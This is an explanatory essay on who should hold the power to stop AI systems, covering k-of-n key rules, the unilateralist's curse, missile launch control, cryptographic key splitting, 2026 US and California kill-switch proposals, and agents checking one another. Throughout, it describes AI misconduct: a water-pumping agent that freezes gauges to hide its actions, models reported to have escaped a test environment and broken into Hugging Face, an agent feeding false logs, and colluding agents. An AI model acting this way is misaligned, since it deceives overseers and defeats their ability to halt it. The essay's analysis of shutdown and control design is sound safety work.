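The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. If a stop switches the pumps to a steady round-the-clock schedule, the company pays €160 a day instead of €144, so a false alarm costs €16 a day. If a stop turns the pumps off, the tanks could be empty within a day. A company with a good fallback can therefore give stop keys to many people.

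A stop key also gives its holder leverage. A regulator with a serious safety concern could threaten a stop to make the company listen, but a holder in a pay dispute could make the same threat.

Sabotage also gets easier, because a thief needs to steal only one key. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one is about 10% with five keys and 64% with fifty.

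Requiring two keys for a stop removes much of this risk and makes a necessary stop only a little more likely to fail. In the table, the chance of an unnecessary stop falls from 41% to 8.1%, while the chance that a necessary one fails rises from 0.001% to 0.046%. The drawback is greater when minutes count, because the first holder has to find a second. The company could instead let any one holder switch the pumps to the fixed schedule for a day, and require a second holder's agreement to keep them on it. The first holder would then have a day to find someone, and the agent would not control the pumps during that time.

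### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a wrongful launch can happen even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. When several people can each take a step alone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for everybody. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

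The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

In the model, a project has a true value V, which may be negative. Each of N people sees V plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that F(x) is the chance of an error below x, the chance that at least one person goes ahead with a harmful project is

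1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, one person acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish and the estimates are right on average, because the outcome depends on the highest estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a project. Their examples include the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interest, but others may come from whichever member has the most pessimistic view of the common good. Applying their model to five key-holders shows both effects.

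| Keys needed to launch | A harmful launch (V = −1) goes ahead | A beneficial launch (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 58% | 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 3.1% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.28% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.01% | 42% |

A unanimity rule blocks more than half of the good launches, and whether that is too cautious depends on the stakes. If harmful and beneficial launches are equally common, requiring four keys instead of three is worthwhile once a bad launch does more than about five times as much harm as a good launch does good. A system that could cut off a region's water easily meets that condition, but a program that drafts newsletters probably doesn't, so a simple majority would be enough for it.

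Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe several ways to do this.

- **Share information** and reasoning before deciding. This can be slow, and people often still disagree afterwards. It can also be self-defeating when the dispute is over whether to release the information.
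- **Raise the bar.** Each person assumes that theirs is the highest estimate and discounts it accordingly. If true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for one person to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision.
- **Let one person decide.** Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the group's bias, though nothing would protect the group from that member's mistakes.
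- **Vote,** and accept the result. Where voting is impossible, each person can ask how a vote would probably have gone.

In the model, a majority vote does almost as well as someone who knew the true value would. In a real case of collective restraint, American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

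The obvious objection is that a lot of progress came from people who acted without anyone's permission. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, treats this as a concession that history does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues make the milder claim that it is unclear whether the principle would have done more good than harm in the past. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

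The objection is stronger against stop rules than launch rules. An engineer who halts the water agent against the majority's wishes is also acting alone, but if the fallback works, the company can reverse the halt the next day, whereas a harmful launch may be impossible to reverse.

Choosing who votes is harder than choosing k. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to carry out a project may be skewed, because people who thought it was a bad idea never developed the ability. A vote among the engineers who built the water agent would have this problem. A careful vote inside one company also doesn't stop a rival from launching a similar system. Obeying national law doesn't solve this either, because the most optimistic country is the one most likely to allow the project.

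### When one mistake fools everyone

All these figures assume that the holders' errors are independent. In practice, the five people approving the water agent would probably look at the same control-room display. If the agent has frozen the gauges, all five would see tanks at 85%.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single deception fools everyone. The risk of a wrongful launch under the three-of-five rule is now

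0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%,

up from 0.86%. Extra keys barely help. Requiring all five brings the risk down to 5.0%, and a five-of-nine rule to 5.1%. No number of keys can get it below 5%, because the common cause defeats all of them at once. Reducing the chance of a shared deception from 5% to 1%, with the original three-of-five rule, lowers the risk to 1.8%.

The company would do better to send one holder to read the float gauge than to recruit four more people who watch the display. This person would also need a veto, because if the display is wrong, the four who rely on it could outvote that holder under a three-of-five rule. Replacing some of the people with AI models may not add independence, because models often make the same mistakes.

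A single fault can also prevent every holder from ordering a stop. If there is a 5% chance that one network outage cuts them all off, then a stop that any of them can order fails at least 5% of the time instead of 0.001%. Dalrymple's expiring permission helps here because the agent stops unless somebody renews the permission, so an outage leads to a halt.

Extra people can also make things worse. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security, for three reasons.

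The first is common-mode error. Each new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers. If one guard in a thousand would help them, and a single insider is enough, going from 10 guards to 50 raises the risk from about 1% to about 5%. The risk grows in the same way as more people hold stop keys that work alone.

The second is social shirking, where people take less care because they expect others to catch the problem. This can cancel the whole benefit of a vote. If knowing that four others will vote raises each key-holder's error rate from 10% to 25%, a three-of-five vote goes wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than one key-holder deciding alone.

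The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take bigger risks. A company with five approvers might let its agent try things it would not allow with only one.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of the three hypotheses, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the effects can follow from Sagan's assumptions, but it doesn't show how large they are at a real plant. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cites interviews with guards as some evidence that expanding a guard force had harmful side effects at some American plants after 2001. But Bunn concludes, and Sagan accepts, that the arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards and don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

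A sensible precaution is to have each key-holder record a judgement, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. This makes shirking easier to notice, but it doesn't help if they all relied on the same false reading.

### How American missile crews share control

For decades, the United States has divided the authority to launch or stop its land-based nuclear missiles. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require at least two authorised people for any operation with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. Two officers staff each underground launch control centre. One may sleep, but both must be awake if, for example, a visitor is present or someone has unlocked the container that holds the authentication codes. Both must authenticate a launch order before acting on it.

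The equipment also enforces the rule. At Delta One, a Cold War control centre described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the two launch switches were 12 feet apart so that no one could turn both keys alone. Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the current system, that a crew turning its keys casts only one vote, and that a launch takes votes from two crews.

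A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin inhibiting it immediately, without waiting for other crews to agree. At least two control centres in a squadron must normally be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. A single launch vote starts a timer, which the U.S. Air Force sets to at least 30 minutes so that other centres have time to notice the vote and cancel it. Apparently, a lone vote could eventually take effect if nobody intervened, which would matter if an attack had destroyed the other centres.

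The rules also cover the loss of stop authority. If only one centre can monitor and inhibit a missile, its crew must either follow special procedures, with both officers awake, or have the missile locked in a safe position. An AI developer could copy this. If the people who can stop the water agent lose their connection to it, the agent should lose its connection to the pumps, and the fixed schedule should take over.

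The override in missile launch control is less suitable for copying. According to Wiese, several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The military wants this because a missile that fails to launch on the president's order is also a failure. Sagan's book on nuclear safety, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, describes the demands that the weapons always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. Few AI systems face anything like the first demand. If a water agent stays off for a day, the fixed schedule takes over, so there is little reason to let a majority overrule someone who wants to stop the agent.

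The missile crews check that the president's order is authentic, not whether the launch is wise. The keys and votes make an unauthorised launch very difficult, but a mistaken order from the president would pass every check. Key-holders for an AI system have to judge whether the launch is a good idea, and that judgement is subject to shared errors and the unilateralist's curse.

The record of the missile force is encouraging but limited. Sagan concluded that the organisations in charge of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than people realised at the time.

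### Petrov Day

LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, has run a much smaller experiment. Since 2019, its staff have often marked September 26 by giving users the power to take down the forum's front page. On that day in 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, treated the report as a false alarm.

| Year | Who could launch alone | Outcome |
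|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 code-holders | The page stayed up |
| 2020 | 270 code-holders | One holder, deceived by a fake message, took it down |
| 2021 | 200 code-holders, half of them on a partner site, the Effective Altruism Forum | Both sites stayed up |
| 2022 | Users above a reputation score that fell during the day | The page went down twice |
| 2024 | Ten players acting as "generals" on two opposing sides | Nobody launched |

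The 2020 takedown shows how easily one deception can defeat a system with many keys. In *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, Pace (2020) had sent each holder a personal code and asked them not to use it. That morning, an account with "admin" in its name told some of them that they were in a special group of 30. It claimed that the site would go down unless at least five of the group entered their codes within 30 minutes and at least 20 within six hours.

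One holder entered a code about seven minutes later. The attacker had invented a k-of-n rule that made entering a code look responsible. The message also reached two members of the forum's staff, who would have recognised it as fake immediately, but they were asleep. If taking down the page had required two codes, the attacker would have had to fool a second person before anyone raised the alarm.

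Group size matters even without an attacker. For a group of 270 to have a 50% chance of getting through the day without a launch, each member's chance of launching that day, for any reason, can be no more than about 1 in 390. For the 1,504 users who could launch by the end of the 2022 exercise, the limit is about 1 in 2,200.

The years without a launch are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019) reports that 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 of them submitted codes, but none of the 18 had been given a real one. One person who had been given a real code found it in a spam folder after the deadline. *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2021) reports that in 2021 only 30 of the 100 code holders on LessWrong opened the email on the day, compared with 70 of the 100 on the partner site, so about half of the 200 holders may not have known they could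 launch.

One commenter in 2019 objected that the exercise did not test the unilateralist's curse, because taking down a website had no public benefit for anyone to overestimate. The criticism is fair, since the exercise tested whether people would resist mischief, curiosity and trickery when little was at stake.

*2024 Petrov Day Retrospective* (Arnold, 2024) describes that year's version of the game, which gave the generals an incentive to launch. About halfway through, the generals promised to tell the other side if anyone on their own side fired, and nobody launched. Two other players had to report incoming missiles using unreliable data. Earlier in the game, while the site was down because of an unrelated bug, one of them left an instruction to report an attack if the number of missiles detected exceeded a threshold. The instruction had about a 40% chance of producing a false warning,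 but the organisers didn't know about it and happened to skip that round.

A software bug, rather than anyone's untrustworthiness, allowed the first takedown in 2022. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) explains that when the page went down, after almost three hours, only 290 users had a high enough score to launch, but the person who did it had a score of zero. New users had no score on record, and the hastily written program blocked only people whose recorded score was too low. A colleague reviewed the code but missed the problem, which trying the button from a new account would have revealed. The water company should test its own keys in the same way, checking that the system blocks people who shouldn't be able to launch it as well as letting in those who should.

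## Splitting authority among organisations

Key-holders inside the water company all work for an employer that saves money while the agent is running. Giving some keys to outsiders, such as a regulator or another country, reduces this conflict of interest but brings in parties who may not trust one another. Cryptography can hold them to an agreed rule. A law can also let a public official order a stop, though lawmakers in the United States disagree about which official.

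### How to split a key

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret key is the number 7. Whoever sets up the system picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x.

The first holder receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives 13, the third 16, and so on. Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find its height at x = 0, which is the key. For example, holders 1 and 3 know the line rises 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3 and the key is 10 − 3 = 7. One holder alone cannot work out the key, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

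To require k holders instead of two, the designer uses a curve that k points determine:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where s is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that k − 1 shares reveal nothing at all about s.

The same split determines who can stop the system. If it needs k of n shares to run, any n − k + 1 holders can halt it by refusing. Under a four-of-five rule, two refusals are enough, so a high threshold for launching makes stopping easy. But this works only if the system needs the shares repeatedly. If the holders assemble the key once and the machine keeps a copy, they can't halt it later by withholding their shares.

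Many systems use multi-signature, which is related to secret sharing but simpler. Each holder has their own complete key, and the system acts only after it receives k valid signatures, so nobody has to assemble a master key.

### An AI that only a quorum can read

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, an informal forum proposal, would use two techniques to keep an AI system encrypted even while it is working. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and produce encrypted answers. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. An obfuscated program would combine the custodians' shares of the key without revealing the whole key to any of them.

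Sending the AI a readable message, or reading its reply, would take a quorum of m out of n shares. If the custodians saw bad behaviour, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. With nine custodians, five would have to destroy their shares if the quorum were five, but only three if it were seven. The machine might go on calculating, but nobody could give it intelligible input or understand its output. Since destruction is permanent, custodians would do better to withhold their shares and investigate first.

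One commenter objected that a power switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, achieves nearly the same thing. One advantage of the proposal is that a stolen copy of the AI, which the switch could not turn off, is useless without the shares.

It offers much less protection against what the AI does with its permitted output. Another commenter pointed out that people have to read the unencrypted output to notice trouble, which makes them the weakest part of the scheme, and the proposal's author agreed. If the water agent asked to put its gauges into maintenance mode, the custodians would see the request in plain text but would have to know why it mattered. An agent that sends a command every 15 minutes would also need 480 individual approvals a day from a quorum of five, and custodians who automated their approvals would no longer be checking the commands.

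The author expects the extra computation to make such a system uncompetitive. If encryption made every calculation 10,000 times slower, an answer that now takes a second would take almost three hours. The author also doesn't know how capable an AI would have to be to break the encryption, which makes it hard to say when the system would stop being safe.

### Chips that need a current licence

Another proposal would build the control into the hardware, so that an advanced AI chip would run only while it had a current operating licence, a short message signed with the issuer's secret key. The chip would check the signature, work for the period or number of operations that the licence covered, and then stop until it received a new one. Several organisations could share the signing key. If enough of them refused to sign, the licences would lapse.

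This applies Dalrymple's expiring permission to hardware. It would work even if nobody knew where a chip was, and a backup generator would not keep a chip running after its licence had expired.

Shorter licences let issuers stop a system sooner, but they also make the issuer a more serious common cause of failure. With 30-day licences, a system has an average of 15 days left when the issuers decide to stop it. Daily licences reduce this to 12 hours, but a day-long outage at the issuer could then stop every licensed chip, including those that hospitals rely on.

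Licensing also doesn't cover chips already in use without the lock, and owners might tamper with the lock on new ones. A licence doesn't depend on what the chip is doing either, so the issuers would keep renewing the water company's licence while the gauges stayed frozen. A country that bought such chips would have to trust the manufacturer and every government able to influence the issuers. If it didn't, it would have a strong reason to buy or build chips without the lock.

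### Countries with separate keys

Several governments could also develop an AI system together and encrypt its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) with a key split among them. In a rough military precedent from around 1960, Britain and the United States each held a key to the American-made Thor missiles based in England, and a launch needed both.

Under a four-of-five rule, no member could run the system alone, and any two could stop it. That protects the members against one government seizing the project, but it also gives any two members leverage in unrelated disputes. The number of shares each member holds matters as much as the threshold. If one country held three of the five shares under a three-of-five rule, it could run the system alone.

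The host country has a further advantage because it controls the building. An ordinary machine has to decrypt the weights to run them, and at that point someone with physical access may be able to copy them. As well as their shares, the other members would need inspectors on site or hardware they all trusted. These safeguards would not restrain a country outside the project.

| Design | What it can prevent | What it costs | Who must be trustworthy |
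|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted AI | Use of a stolen copy, or any use without a quorum | Very slow computing and constant work for custodians | Custodians, whoever hands out the shares, hardware makers |
| Licensed chips | Long-running use after the issuers object | New hardware, and a risk that one outage stops everything | Chipmakers and licence issuers |
| Multinational keys | One member running the system alone | Slow decisions and leverage for small groups | The host country, and enough members to form a quorum |

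### Two thefts from shared-key systems

Cryptocurrency firms have guarded large sums with k-of-n rules for years. Two thefts involving multi-signature systems show how such rules fail in practice. The FBI attributed both to North Korea.

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game *Axie Infinity*. In 2022, withdrawals from the bridge connecting it to the larger Ethereum blockchain needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, said it ran four of them. A separate organisation, the Axie DAO, ran another and had let Sky Mavis sign for it in late 2021 to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission.

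On March 23, 2022, attackers who had broken into Sky Mavis used the company's four keys and the leftover permission to take 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. The total was worth roughly $620 million. The attackers produced the signatures themselves, so the validators' owners were never asked to approve the withdrawals. Sky Mavis discovered the theft six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

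If each of the nine keys had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least five would be about 1 in 2.7 million. If a single break-in with the same 2% chance exposed five keys, the chance would be 1 in 50. Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. That helps only if the eight keys belong to organisations that an attacker has to break into separately.

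The Bybit theft was different because real people approved it. On February 21, 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange was moving ether out of a wallet that it normally kept offline. Three authorised signers provided the three signatures the transfer needed. Their screens showed a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but the transaction they signed replaced the program that governed the offline wallet and gave the attackers control of it. The attackers stole about $1.5 billion.

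Investigators traced the deception to Safe{Wallet}, the outside software that Bybit's signers used. The attackers had compromised a developer's computer at the software's maker and planted code that targeted Bybit. The signers' hardware devices kept their keys secret but did not show the full effect of the transaction in a form the signers could easily check. Additional signers using the same software would probably have approved the transaction too.

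Custodians of an encrypted AI would face the same danger if they all read its output through one program. At least one of them should check requests on separately built software, much as one of the water company's key-holders should read the float gauge. The scheme's designer should also count how many break-ins it would take to obtain a quorum, and repeat the count whenever someone delegates a key.

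### Who can order a stop in late 2026

The US government has already used one improvised stop power. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export-control directive calling on Anthropic to suspend some access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The Commerce Department administers export controls to keep sensitive technology from certain foreign recipients. These controls are a poor basis for a general stop power because they don't specify which model behaviour justifies a halt or what should replace the halted model.

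A second event that summer increased the pressure for a dedicated law. Anadolu Agency reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one still in internal testing, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to pursue a narrow test objective. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the June directive as one reason.

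| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Before the House, with a revised outline but no revised text |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that runs the system | One senator blocked a fast-track vote |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Bills drafted, but no shutdown power in law |

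The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers AI development as well as use. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The original version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed on November 19 to let states keep stricter rules.

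Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Rand Paul objected, which blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

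### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if its development used more than $100 million of computing power at market prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, would update these definitions every year.

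Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut it down. The secretary could issue an emergency order after any of four kinds of incident outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
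- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these includes a model changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. It would probably cover a water agent that froze its gauges, if the agent ran on a large enough model. But the definition has no minimum level of harm, so read literally, it could also cover a chatbot that writes needlessly long answers because its training rewarded length. Preventing overreaction would then depend mostly on the requirement that orders be proportionate.

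The bill also asks the secretary to consider requiring a graduated response. A company might first slow a model down or disable one ability, then suspend the model, then shut it down. The company might also move the work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The secretary would have to consider whether any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

These provisions concern the company's technical preparations. The section on emergency orders requires proportionate action and gives examples from the list of ways to stop the model or cut off access, but it doesn't mention backups or earlier versions. An order could presumably include them, but stating this explicitly would be safer. If 40 water companies used agents built on one model, an order to stop that model would halt all 40 agents at once, and the developer would have to notify the companies only as far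 as practicable. Each company would need a fixed schedule that started automatically.

The secretary would decide alone after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, in keeping with the principle that a halt should need few approvals. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary would have five days to answer, with no reply counting as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days. But the bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so its rules for restarting are much vaguer than those for stopping.

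Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. That exceeds the company's daily revenue from the system if the system earns it less than $7.3 billion a year, but a larger company might find it cheaper to pay for a few days than to stop. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to go to court.

It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began in an internal test, and the bill excludes structured testing. Arguably, the test ended once the models escaped their controlled environment, but the bill's text is unclear on this point. One of the models was also unreleased, and the bill targets systems that companies offer to others. Lawmakers could clarify the testing exemption by stating that it ends when a system acts outside the test environment.

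A government order, however well drafted, would come too late for the water network, because a company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the tanks run dry about a day and a half after the agent freezes the gauges. Such orders are better suited to problems that continue for weeks or could spread to many users.

### California's version

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required some developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On September 18, 2026, he signed an executive order asking officials and outside experts to study the idea again. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

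The state published the resulting recommendations in November. Developers would have to show they could shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, which is still too slow for the water network.

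Under the state proposal, officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, whereas the federal bill would require the homeland security secretary to determine first that an incident had occurred. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes several limits on the state's power. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate after each order.

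The evidence would come partly from licensed auditors, who would give the state their unredacted findings. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that choose them. The panel therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

None of these recommendations is binding. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, and that he would issue another order the following week so agencies could start preparing. The new legislature meets on December 7, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into the law", as CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports.

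In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that the state can act sooner than Congress, where supporters would have to overcome a presidential veto. He thinks a court challenge is a bigger threat to the plan than a federal law overriding it. He also argues that companies could not move their researchers out of California within months, and that the rules can, with some limits, apply to companies that do business in the state. That would help with large developers, but an agent already running in another state or country is harder to reach.

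### Why nobody can simply pull the plug

Even when an official has clear authority and decides to use it, someone still has to carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, concludes that US officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system. The report ranks the possible responses from least to most disruptive.

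| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has been compromised |
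| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
| 6. Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

The final step matters only if the earlier ones fail. Developers might be unwilling or unable to act, the system might have turned their credentials and monitoring against them, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all four problems on purpose. The six steps are therefore open to common-cause failure.

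In the main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted copy.

The AI Kill Switch Act might not help much in this case. A mid-sized firm could easily fall below the Act's revenue threshold. The original developer would probably be covered, but it could not shut down a copy running on hardware it doesn't control. Encrypting the weights or licensing the chips could help, since either would give someone other than the firm a way to stop the copy.

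Cutting the power would not be quick either. Officials would first have to find the right building, and many smaller sites could host a model because running one takes far less computing power than training it. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a court order is the more realistic way to compel a shutdown if the companies won't act, though that takes time too. They accept that no power cut will work on an agent that can move to new machines faster than people can find it and issue an order.

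They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. The criticism is only partly fair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires companies to build shutdown tools and lets officials inspect them afterwards. But those tools cover only the first three steps of the ladder, and the bill does little to prepare data-centre operators, network companies or utilities for the rest.

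### Matching the switch to the incident

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a kill switch as a choice among many possible interventions. These range from blocking one internet address to cutting many connections, and from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre. Each intervention has an owner who has the technical means to carry it out and may not be the developer.

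An official therefore needs to know where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention, how to reach them and how to check that it worked. In the water network, the narrowest effective step is to block the gauges' maintenance command and start the fixed schedule. The water company controls both. An order to the model's developer would also stop the agent, but it would affect all the developer's other customers and leave the gauges frozen.

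This suggests that governments should practise before an emergency. They could keep a contact list and hold a yearly drill with developers, cloud providers and data centres to test whether an order could reach the right people. Halting one model during a drill, with its customers' fallback systems ready, would also show who depends on it.

### The case against a government switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in their Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearest on the first question because it names an official. But its definition of lost control is very broad, and an order against one model could affect businesses that neither the official nor the developer knows about.

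Rand Paul objected to this breadth, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's financial thresholds would exempt most such software, but not the large model it might run on. Stopping that model by mistake could interrupt medical services that were working properly.

Officials could also misuse the power, for example by threatening a company with a shutdown over an unrelated dispute or by favouring a competitor. Court review and the required report to Congress would discourage this, but both could come after a costly interruption. Concentrating the power in one office also creates a target for anyone who can deceive or impersonate it. The House bill reduces this last risk by leaving the controls with the companies, so an attacker who forged an order would still have to get a company to carry it out.

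The opposite danger is that officials will not use the power they hold. In September 2026, President Donald Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". An official who agreed might ignore a real warning, and companies might wait for an order instead of acting on their own.

Despite these objections, a switch that only the company controls is still unsafe, because a developer can be slow to give up revenue and may have lost control of its own monitoring. It makes more sense to let either the company or the government stop a system, and to limit how long the government can act alone.

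Congress could adapt the one-day stop suggested for the water company. The homeland security secretary could order a halt immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, seven days unless a court extended it. A mistaken or abusive order would then end quickly, and officials would not have to wait for a judge in a real emergency. Companies would still need fallbacks that could run for at least seven days.

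## Splitting authority among AI agents

People can't check every command that an AI agent sends to a pump, but other AI agents could. Some designers therefore propose that no AI system should be able to act alone. One option is to require several agents to agree on each action, as under a k-of-n rule, where at least k of the n agents must approve. Another is to have different agents plan, approve and carry out the work.

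### The case for separate agents

The water company could divide its agent's work among three agents. A planner writes the pumping schedules and earns its score by cutting energy costs. A pump agent carries out approved schedules and can send only pump commands. A maintenance agent controls the gauges, and its score has nothing to do with energy. The planner would still gain from frozen gauges, but it would need the maintenance agent's help to freeze them.

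Agents that share divided authority might collude. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can prevent this even among systems far more capable than people. Collusion is easiest when it needs only a few agents, can succeed even if a few agents refuse, and involves similar agents that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Designers can reverse these conditions by using many different agents, limiting which ones can communicate, telling each agent only what its task requires, and rewarding critics for finding faults.

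In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes how the work could be divided. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among the plans with advice from other systems, specialised agents carry out small steps, and separate systems monitor the results.

The voting rule also matters. If all five critics must approve a plan, one honest critic can block it, but under majority rule three colluding critics can approve it.

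The standard objection is that if very capable systems all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that their designers didn't foresee. Copies of one model might not need to exchange messages, since each could predict what the others would do. Drexler's conditions make collusion harder but don't rule it out. They are also a reason not to build a team in the simplest way, by running the same model in every role and letting the agents share their files.

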